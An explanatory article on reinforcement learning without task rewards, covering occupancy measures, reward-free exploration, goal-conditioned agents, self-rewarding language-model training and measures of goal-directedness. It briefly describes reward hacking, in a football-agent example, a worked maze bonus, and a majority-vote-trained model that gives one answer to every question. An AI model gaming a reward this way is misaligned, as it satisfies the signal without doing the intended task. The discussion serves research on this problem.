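# Goal-directed behaviour in reinforcement learning without rewards

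## Agents, rewards and learning without a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and in the usual set-up it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) count the Go program AlphaGo and the reasoning language model DeepSeek-R1 among the method's successes in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

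A smaller line of research trains agents without a task reward. These agents learn to reach states they are shown, to seek what they cannot yet predict, or to keep many future states within reach. Nearly all of this work uses simulated robots, mazes and games. Some of the agents behave in ways that look purposeful. For example, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained a simulated humanoid that vaults over a wall on its way to a target, although nobody rewarded it for vaulting or showed it how.

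### A maze with three cells

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, from left to right. Its state is the cell it stands in, and its actions are "left" and "right". The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state for each state and action. For example, "right" from A leads to B, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Dynamics can involve chance, as they would if the floor were slippery. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". An episode is one attempt, from a starting state until the corridor is reset.

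Larger problems have the same parts. For Wang and colleagues' humanoid, an observation is a list of 268 numbers, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in C and 0 for every other step. Most methods multiply a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so shorter routes are worth more. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. With γ = 0.99, the interaction then lasts about 100 steps on average.

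A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward and a discount. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always right", a step right from B earns 1 at once, and each later step earns another 1, discounted by a further factor of 0.9, so the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From A, the same rewards start one step later, so a step right is worth 9. A step left from A hits the wall and delays the rewards by one more step, so it is worth 8.1.

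| Cell | Q for "left" | Q for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 9 |
| B | 8.1 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 10 |

An agent that knows these six numbers can act well without planning, because in every cell it only has to pick the action with the larger value. Q-learning, a standard method for learning them, starts with zeros and after each step moves Q(s, a) toward the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next cell. Suppose the agent walks from A to B to C and the episode stops there. The step from A to B changes nothing, since B's values are still 0. The step from B to C raises Q(B, right) to 1. Q(A, right) rises only on a second walk, to 0.9. The effect of the reward spreads backwards one cell per walk, and the values reach 9 and 10 only if episodes are longer and the agent stays in C. This slow spread hardly matters with three cells, but in a long maze the agent may also wander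 for a very long time before it receives its first reward.

### Taking the reward away

Strike the reward from the list and a controlled Markov process remains, which Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, describe as "an MDP without a reward function". There is nothing left to add up. What one can still describe is where the agent goes, and the standard description is the discounted occupancy measure, the distribution over future states that a policy visits, with later states counting for less:

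ρ(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₁ = s) + γ P(s₂ = s) + γ² P(s₃ = s) + …]

Here P(s₁ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after one step, P(s₂ = s) is the probability after two, and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the values of ρ sum to 1. If an experimenter stops the run after each step with probability 1 − γ, then ρ(C) is the probability that the agent is in cell C when the run stops.

The agent starts in A and follows the "always right" policy, with γ = 0.9. After one step it is in B, which contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. After two steps it is in C, which contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It stays in C, adding 0.081, 0.0729 and so on, and the terms for C sum to 0.9. The agent never returns to A. The coin-tossing policy requires solving a small set of linear equations instead, and the resulting values are much more even across the states.

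| Policy, starting in A | ρ(A) | ρ(B) | ρ(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Coin toss | 0.373 | 0.345 | 0.282 |

Papers differ on whether to count the starting state. Ji and colleagues start counting at the next state, as above. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) includes the starting state and omits the factor 1 − γ. With the starting state included but the factor kept, "always right" gives 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, which is the same information shifted by one step.

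*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a policy's value can be calculated by multiplying each state's occupancy by its reward, adding up the results, and dividing the total by 1 − γ. For "always right" that is 0.9 × 1 / 0.1 = 9, the number in the first table. For the coin toss it is 2.82. The occupancies depend only on the policy and the maze, so if somebody moves the reward from C to B, the agent can calculate its policy's new value without taking another step.

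Future occupancy can also be treated as a value, and reward-free goal-reaching depends on this. If only being in C counts, the value of an action is the future occupancy of C, up to a constant. An agent can therefore learn to reach C by using its own record of where it went to learn which actions make C more likely later. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) states formally that the occupancy of a goal is the Q-function for a reward equal, up to a constant, to the probability of stepping into that goal next. Neither a person nor the environment has to supply this reward.

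### The machinery of training

A table of Q-values is practical for three cells but not for a robot, whose joints can take infinitely many positions and torques. Neural networks replace the table, usually a critic that scores actions and an actor that chooses them. In cell A of the maze, the critic would output about 9 for "right" and 8.1 for "left", so training would shift the actor toward "right". Both networks perform poorly at first and improve together.

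The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps from which the learning algorithm draws random samples. The algorithm can use each step many times, and random sampling mixes up consecutive steps, which tend to be similar. Bortkiewicz and colleagues kept 10 million steps in the buffer and trained for 50 million, so by the end the buffer held the latest fifth of the run.

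A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It affects, among other things, the networks' initial weights and the agent's early random actions. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce very different results, so a striking behaviour from a single seed is weak evidence about a method. For their main benchmark, Bortkiewicz and colleagues ran 10 seeds per task and reported the average of the middle half of the results.

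In self-supervised learning, the data contain the answers that the network has to predict. A language model, for example, predicts the next word of a text that already contains it. In reinforcement learning, Bortkiewicz and colleagues use the term for methods that learn from interaction without a reward signal. They point out that, unlike in language and vision, the agent collects its own dataset. If it leaves A for C and gets stuck in B, the trip is still a correct example of how to reach B. But an agent that never leaves A collects no examples of how to reach anywhere else.

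### Bits and divergences

Mutual information, one of two quantities from information theory that recur in all of this work, measures in bits how much knowing one variable tells you about another. If the agent starts in B and chooses left or right by tossing a fair coin, the cell it lands in reveals the choice completely, so action and outcome share 1 bit. If a slippery floor sends it the wrong way one time in ten, they share about 0.53 bits, and if both doors are locked, they share none. Empowerment is a mutual information between what an agent chooses and where it later ends up.

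The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q (unrelated to the Q-function). It is the average of log₂(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, and it is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The KL divergence from the occupancy of "always right" to that of the coin toss is about 1.33 bits. In the opposite direction it is infinite, because the coin-tosser spends time in A, which has probability 0 under "always right". KL divergence is therefore not an ordinary distance, since it depends on the order of the distributions. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from the distribution of outcomes for each choice the agent might make to the distribution of outcomes overall.

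### Why people drop the reward

The most obvious reason to learn without a reward is that rewards are hard to write. Yu and colleagues observe that research environments usually come with a reward, while many real applications have only descriptive guidelines that somebody must turn into a number. Even for a simulated walker, a standard test problem, somebody had to decide how much weight to give staying up, moving forward and a penalty for effort. A reward for tidying a kitchen would be much harder to write.

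Rewarding only success avoids most of that labour, but such a reward is sparse, meaning that it is 0 for almost everything the agent does. Wang and colleagues note that a sparse reward after a long sequence of observations provides "very few bits of feedback" compared with the number of parameters to train. A rough calculation supports this. An episode that ends in a plain success or failure yields at most 1 bit, and if the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.011 bits. By comparison, one of the slimmer networks in their experiments, 32 layers deep, has around 2 million parameters.

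Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared reward-free contrastive agents with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, on eight simulated tasks. They gave soft actor-critic a sparse reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere. The contrastive agents did better on most of the tasks. This is evidence against sparse rewards, but the comparison did not include a carefully graded reward, so it does not show how well one would have worked.

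An agent can maximise a badly written reward without doing what its designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) lists it among the recurring failures of reward design. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The same fault can occur in the maze if a designer adds a bonus for each step from A to B to encourage progress. With a bonus of 2, walking straight to C is worth 11 and shuttling between A and B forever is worth about 10.5, so the agent goes to C. With a bonus of 3, the figures are 12 and 15.8, and the best policy never reaches C.

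Murphy also describes a fix, potential-based shaping, which in effect takes the bonus back when the agent retreats. The best policy therefore stays the same even if the bonus is poorly chosen, but the method can't correct a reward that was wrong to begin with.

This last motive seems the weakest reason for going without a reward, because an agent can also maximise an internally computed signal in ways that nobody wanted. When Ji and colleagues trained empowerment-seeking agents in Crafter, a survival game, they counted only control over the agent's inventory. Control over its health would have included, for instance, a skill for lowering it.

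### What takes the reward's place

Three families of methods let an agent learn without an external reward. In contrastive goal-conditioned learning, the agent receives a goal state as an extra input and learns from its own past trajectories which actions make it more likely to reach that state later. In curiosity-driven learning, the agent computes its own reward from novelty, its prediction errors or the information it gains. In empowerment-based learning, the agent moves toward states where its choices most affect what happens next.

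If an agent is trained with a task reward, we can say it is trying to get that reward, though this is sometimes wrong. Without a task reward, it is an open question whether capable goal-seeking arises at all and, if it does, toward what goals. It is also unclear how anyone could tell. In a three-cell corridor, one can watch the agent. In the humanoid experiments of Wang and colleagues, agents with shallow networks fell over or threw themselves toward the target, while agents with deeper networks walked to it. Counting how often each agent touched the target would not always distinguish one that fell from one that was trying to reach it.

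## What "reward-free" leaves out and what people still specify

Researchers call learning "reward-free" in at least four situations. The reward may arrive only after the agent has finished exploring. The agent may compute its own reward, for example from its prediction errors. A person may give the agent a goal state instead of a reward. Or the training objective may contain no reward but can be rewritten algebraically as one. These situations can overlap. For example, Wang and colleagues' humanoid received a goal state, and its training objective can also be rewritten as a reward.

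In all four situations, "reward-free" means only that neither the environment nor a person gives the agent a task reward while it learns.

### A reward that arrives after exploration

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in an unknown environment for a number of episodes, without any reward, and records what happens. In the planning phase, somebody supplies a reward function, and the agent must work out a near-optimal policy from its records, without further interaction. This split is meant to save data, because engineers often rewrite a reward many times before they get the behaviour they want, and the agent would otherwise have to explore afresh each time.

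In an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the algorithm finds, with high probability, policies whose expected total reward is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best possible. This guarantee holds for any number of reward functions, even if somebody picks each new one after seeing the previous result. The number of exploration episodes grows roughly as H⁵S²A/ε², ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks.

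Jin and colleagues also proved that any reward-free algorithm needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes. If the agent knows the reward in advance, about SAH²/ε² are enough. Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by about S, which is 3 in the corridor and 10,000 in a maze with 10,000 cells.

In this literature, "reward-free" means that the agent receives no reward from outside, but the algorithm still creates rewards internally. For each state and time step, it defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method to learn policies that earn it. It collects its data by drawing policies at random from the whole set. The proof ignores states that are almost impossible to reach, since they can hardly affect any policy's total reward. A follow-up, *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with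 Linear Function Approximation* (2020), calls its internal signal an "exploration-driven reward".

### The reward hidden in a goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the state they wanted, such as a green block in the left-hand bin. The agent's objective was to maximise the discounted occupancy of that state.

As noted earlier, the occupancy of a goal is also the Q-function of a certain reward. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write that reward as follows for a goal g:

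r(s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(next state = g | s, a)

To see why, add up the expected rewards from some starting state and action, discounting each by γ per step of delay:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₁ = g) + γ P(s₂ = g) + γ² P(s₃ = g) + …]

The right-hand side is the occupancy of g. With C as the goal, "always right" in the corridor gives a total of 0.9, as calculated earlier.

In a continuous space the chance of landing on one exact state is normally zero, so P becomes a probability density. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent in such a space would never receive a plain reward for being exactly at the goal.

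A sceptic can now argue that goal-reaching agents are not reward-free:

1. A goal-reaching agent learns to maximise the occupancy of its goal.
2. That occupancy equals the discounted total of the reward r.
3. If an agent learns to maximise the total of some reward, it has been trained on that reward.
4. So the agent has been trained on a reward.

The first premise is roughly true, although a real agent maximises a network's estimate of the occupancy. The second is a theorem. The mistake is in the third, which treats a reward that describes the objective as one that was used in training. Nobody had to write, measure or deliver r, and measuring it would require the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Eysenbach and colleagues use r for analysis, but their method never estimates it. The agent learns from recorded states and actions, using a critic that distinguishes true future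 states from random ones.

The third premise is also too broad. For any policy, one can write a reward of 1 for whatever that policy does and 0 for everything else, so if the existence of such a reward were enough, no agent would be reward-free.

Still, the rewriting is informative, because some objectives can't be expressed as a fixed reward. Suppose an agent starts in B and its objective is to spread its visits as evenly as possible, measured by the entropy of its occupancy. "Always left" puts all the occupancy on A, and "always right" puts it all on C, so each has an entropy of 0 bits. An agent that tosses a coin at the start and then sticks to one direction has an entropy of 1 bit. Under any fixed reward, the coin-tosser's expected return is the average of the other two. A reward that gave those two 0 would therefore give the coin-tosser 0 instead of 1, so no fixed reward reproduces this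 objective.

Where a fixed reward exists, the agent has the preferences of a reward maximiser. With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal after eight steps and staying there has a value of 0.48. A shortcut that reaches the goal after one step half the time, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever, has a value of 0.5, so the agent should take the shortcut. No one specified a reward for gambling, and the preference follows from the γ that somebody chose. The sceptic is therefore right that people still specify much of what a reward would have specified, through the goal and the discount.

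Papers can be confusing about whether they use rewards. Wang and colleagues state that they provide no rewards, but then describe a "sparse reward setting" with a reward of 1 near the goal. Liu and colleagues explain that a similar signal in their experiments marks an episode as a success, and that a few of the algorithms they compare against train on it, but the contrastive agent does not need it.

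### What people still supply

Even without a reward, the designer of an experiment makes many decisions that affect what the agent learns. For goal-conditioned learning, the main ones are these:

| Decision | What it settles in goal-conditioned learning |
|---|---|
| Goal | Which state to reach, or which range of goals to practise |
| Relevant variables | Which parts of the state must match the goal, and how closely |
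| Discount | How much an early arrival is worth compared with a late one |
| Resets | Where each attempt starts |
| Episode endings | How long an attempt lasts, and whether a fall ends it |
| Simulator | The physics, the observations and the available actions |
| Checkpoint | Which saved copy of the networks to use or report |

The most important thing people still specify may be which variables count towards the goal. In Wang and colleagues' formal set-up, a goal can consist of only some of the numbers that make up a state. If only a humanoid's position counts, falling onto the target is as good as walking to it, but falling no longer works if posture counts too. A designer can therefore change the behaviour a great deal by choosing the variables, without writing any reward.

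Resets are easy to overlook because they take no effort in a simulator. Liu and colleagues' agent first got the block into the correct bin after an average of 9,329 attempts. With a physical robot, somebody would have had to put the block back thousands of times.

Ending an episode can act as a hidden penalty. If every fall ends the attempt, the data contain no examples of the robot reaching anything after a fall, so they favour staying upright.

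Choosing a checkpoint usually requires a score, often the same signal the agent trained without. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this by reporting an average over the last five epochs (stretches of training) instead of the best result in the run. This limits cherry-picking within a run, but it doesn't undo choices that researchers made earlier by looking at scores.

### Language models that mark their own work

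Language models are a harder case. To improve a model's reasoning, developers often have it answer questions and reward the answers that a program marks correct. The model is the policy, the question is the state and the response is the action. In 2025 several groups stopped using correct answers and instead computed the reward from the model's own responses.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a majority vote in place of known correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and each response that matches the most common final answer earns a reward of 1. They trained on the test questions themselves, with the answers withheld. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, but that of Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0.

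*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the model's confidence instead. The reward was the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's prediction at each token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over all tokens. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 prediction would score 0 bits and a 90–10 prediction about 0.74. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.6% for training on correct answers.

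Both methods are reward-free in the sense used above, because the model computes the reward from its own output. They are unusual among intrinsic rewards. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) observes that confidence rewards reduce entropy, whereas exploration methods mostly increase it. A model that earns rewards from a compiler or a proof checker is not reward-free in this sense, because the environment delivers a task reward even if no person wrote the answers.

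The gains do not last. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. They also tuned the settings of five internal rewards, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

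The internal rewards failed in different ways. A reward for the total probability of a response produced very short responses, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average entropy produced repetition. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in majority-vote training, accuracy peaked at about 400 to 600 steps on one dataset, and the model later gave almost the same final answer to every question. Doing so maximizes the reward, because identical answers always match the majority.

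He and colleagues explain part of this with a theorem about a single question. Suppose a model's most common answer is 12, given in 40% of its responses. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of 12 by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, the share of responses giving 12 would rise from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether or not 12 is correct. When He and colleagues trained on 25 questions one at a time, using an entropy reward, the correctness of the model's top answer changed in only 3 cases.

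That can't be the whole explanation, because Zuo and colleagues' models did better than their initial majority answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that less than 1% of the change in a model's response to a question comes from that question's own reward. The rest comes from the other questions in the batch. Wrong votes on unrelated questions largely cancel because they push the network in unrelated directions, while correct votes push it in a shared direction. In one batch, the combined update made correct responses more likely on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. Training on correct answers still produced better final results than training on majority votes.

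*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) argues that the same sharing can also cause the collapse. Suppose a change in the network makes the answer 0 slightly likelier on every question. 0 then wins a few more of the close votes, which strengthens the tendency and leads to more wins. With more questions, each one settles on its own answer more slowly, so the common tendency has longer to grow. This fits He and colleagues' finding that runs with 128 questions or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. In a small network, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared direction.

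These results suggest that self-marking works only while a model's mistakes have little in common. The experiments mostly used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the step counts may not apply to larger models.

In most of these experiments people still wrote the questions, although *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) has the model write those too. People also chose the training text, which seems to matter even more. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models, which had seen much more mathematics in training, could improve by training on self-generated rewards where Llama models failed. A Llama model succeeded after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning.

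Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with correct answers to decide when to stop training, before accuracy collapses. Although these answers are never used to update the network's weights, people use them to choose which checkpoint to keep, so the run still uses a task reward.

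## What makes an agent goal-directed

Wang and colleagues' humanoid vaults over a wall on its way to a target, and most people would say it is trying to get there. That description is informative only if some behaviour would count as not trying. Defining trying as maximising some reward doesn't help because, as noted earlier, for any behaviour one can write a reward that it maximises.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, in any environment, every policy is optimal for some reward. If the policy is deterministic, some reward makes it the only optimal one. For example, an agent in a corridor with cells A, B and C might step left in A, right in B and left in C. If it starts in A it stays there, and otherwise it moves back and forth between B and C forever. It doesn't seem to pursue a goal, yet its policy is optimal if these three moves each earn a reward of 1 and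 all others earn 0.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview by the research group AI Impacts, makes the same point about a single history of behaviour, which a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) could rate above all others. It credits the point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who was arguing that consistent choices alone don't imply that advanced AI must be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that consistency still pushes in that direction, and describes goal-directed behaviour as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

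The word "outcomes" rules out the trick reward above, which rewards actions. Suppose the reward can depend only on which cell the agent is in. Then staying in A is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, stepping right from B only if C is worth at least as much as A, and stepping left from C only if B is worth at least as much as C. Together, these conditions mean that all three cells are worth the same, so the policy is optimal only if the reward is the same in every cell.

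One way to avoid the triviality problem is to limit what the reward can depend on. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) limits how complicated the reward can be, by comparing how often a policy is optimal for rewards on a few transitions with how often it is optimal for rewards on all of them. Other researchers ask whether a goal helps to predict the behaviour, whether the behaviour would change if actions had different effects, or whether the agent can achieve many different goals.

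### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of explaining a system. Someone taking the physical stance predicts its behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. On Dennett's account, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it.

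*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network is a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case.

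They then turned the idea into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer starts out considering it equally likely that the triangle is a "device", which follows a fixed rule based on its last move and what is in front of it, or an "agent", which takes a shortest route to one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. The observer works out how probable the path is under each explanation and applies Bayes' rule.

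A straight walk to the magenta balloon favoured "agent" over "device" by about 940 to 1, and 25 steps of running in circles favoured "device" by more than 100 million to 1. A roundabout walk to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of 36, still favoured "agent".

Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked more like the path of a device than of an agent until the observer also considered agents that change goals. The result therefore depends on which agents the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept this by calling the probability subjective.

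### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett, but they measure how much better we can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They call this measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Since a clumsy agent can have a goal too, the prediction shouldn't assume perfect play. For each level of success at a candidate utility function U, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these policies have the form

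π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q_β(s, a))

where Q_β is a version of the Q-function adapted to policies with some randomness. The number β sets how strongly the policy prefers better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The score of an actual policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

Here |A| is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and E_π is the average over what the policy really does. If nobody knows the utility function, one takes a set 𝒰 of candidates and keeps the best score:

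MEG_𝒰(π) = max over U in 𝒰 of MEG_U(π)

Suppose an agent has two actions and chooses the one that leads to the goal 90% of the time. Let U be 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is about 1.1, because the model then picks that action 90% of the time too. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33, while guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats).

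| Share of goalward choices | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

An agent that avoids the goal 90% of the time also scores 0.37, since a negative β predicts its behaviour just as well. MEG therefore measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the agent seeks the goal or avoids it. Doubling the utility function leaves the score unchanged, and an agent always scores 0 for something it can't affect. Scores add up over decisions, so an agent making ten two-way choices can score up to 6.9 nats. This means scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

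MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge. As they made policies more random, the score fell towards 0. When they made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, the score for the official reward fell, because more policies did well by luck. But the best score over all the candidate utilities stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower utility for those squares alone predicted its behaviour better than the official reward did.

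The score's main weakness is that it depends on the choice of candidate utilities. If the utilities can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which makes the measure trivial again. If they leave out what the agent cares about, the score can be far too low. Suppose a robot in cell B receives the instruction "A" or "C" equally often and always obeys. A utility that depends only on the final cell doesn't help predict whether the robot will go left or right, so the score is 0. If the utility can also depend on the instruction, the score is 0.69, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues note that goal-conditioned agents need utilities that include the instruction in this way.

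Computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be intractable when there are many variables. If a neural network represents the utility function, the search can miss the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG. The score also depends on where the agent spends its time, so two nearly identical policies that differ in their first move can get very different scores.

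Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that behaviour rarely shows which goal an agent has. A mouse that runs to the cheese, for example, may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also argue that the calculations become intractable once several agents influence one another. Their view is closer than it seems to that of MacDermott and colleagues, who already treat the score as evidence relative to a chosen set of variables. A relative measure can still be useful, as speed is, but calling an agent "goal-directed" tells readers little unless the outcomes considered are also named.

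### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe to argue against purely observational tests, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. Someone who only watches the rock cannot easily rule out that it is there to stop the water. The rock does not meet the definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

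In one worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Aiming right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and aiming left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change aims left. In the original setup, the mouse should also aim left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slips.

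The same method can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it never cared about its position as such.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to the actor and critic networks introduced earlier. It identifies two agents with different objectives. The critic tries to predict rewards correctly, and the actor only tries to follow the critic's advice. Neither appears to be trying to influence the reward on its own, but together they clearly are. Whether the method finds an agent that is trying to influence the reward therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

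This matters most for trained policies. Once its weights are fixed, a typical policy carries on as before even if its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that such a policy is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is, because the adapting happens during training. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency" and says that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

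The test requires changing the environment and giving the system a chance to learn of the change, so watching the system is not enough. Such changes are easy to make, at least in simulators. The proof that the method correctly identifies agents also assumes that they always choose optimally.

### Competence across many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume only that an agent does well at many goals that people might give it, without considering what the agent wants. They prove that any such agent must have learned how its environment works.

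The environment has finitely many states and fixed dynamics, and the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach C, then return to A", or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of stages in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

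Under these assumptions, someone who knows only the policy can estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a step right from B leads to C with probability 0.9, and δ is 0.1. The error in estimating this probability from the agent's behaviour is then at most 0.14 if the agent handles goals of depth 11, and at most 0.045 if it handles goals of depth 101. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error at depth 101 is at most about 0.13.

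The proof has the agent choose between two goals. The agent must step right from B ten times, returning to B in between, and can aim to land in C either at most r times or more than r times. A good agent picks the likelier goal, and its actions show which one it picked. As r rises, the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r". If the probability P of landing in C is 0.9, an optimal agent switches at r = 9, which is enough to show that P is between about 0.84 and 0.93. Using more than ten attempts narrows the range.

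Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must meet on the next step need not contain any such information. It has to identify the action most likely to work, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that action is to work.

An experiment tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

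The theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, in the sense that one can extract the probabilities from it, but it doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. It also requires the agent to observe the full state, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of it.

A more basic limitation is that the bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1, the kind given to most robots in reward-free research. Wang and colleagues' humanoid, for example, receives one target at a time. It may well have learned a model of its world, but the theorem doesn't prove that it has.

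### Given, represented and own goals

An agent can do well on all of these tests without anyone knowing where its goal came from. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Somebody gives the agent a goal, for example by feeding in the coordinates of a target.
- The agent represents a goal, meaning that something inside it carries information about the goal and affects what it does.
- The agent has a goal of its own, meaning that it keeps pursuing an outcome when nobody has asked for it, or when somebody has asked for something else.

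An agent in a corridor might ignore its instructions and always end up in C. People give it the goal A half the time, but it doesn't represent that goal. It may have C as a goal of its own, or it may just have a habit of pressing "right". To find out, one could swap the effects of the two actions, let the agent learn, and see whether it still gets to C.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for both given and represented goals in one system, the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They asked it to move to a goal square on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

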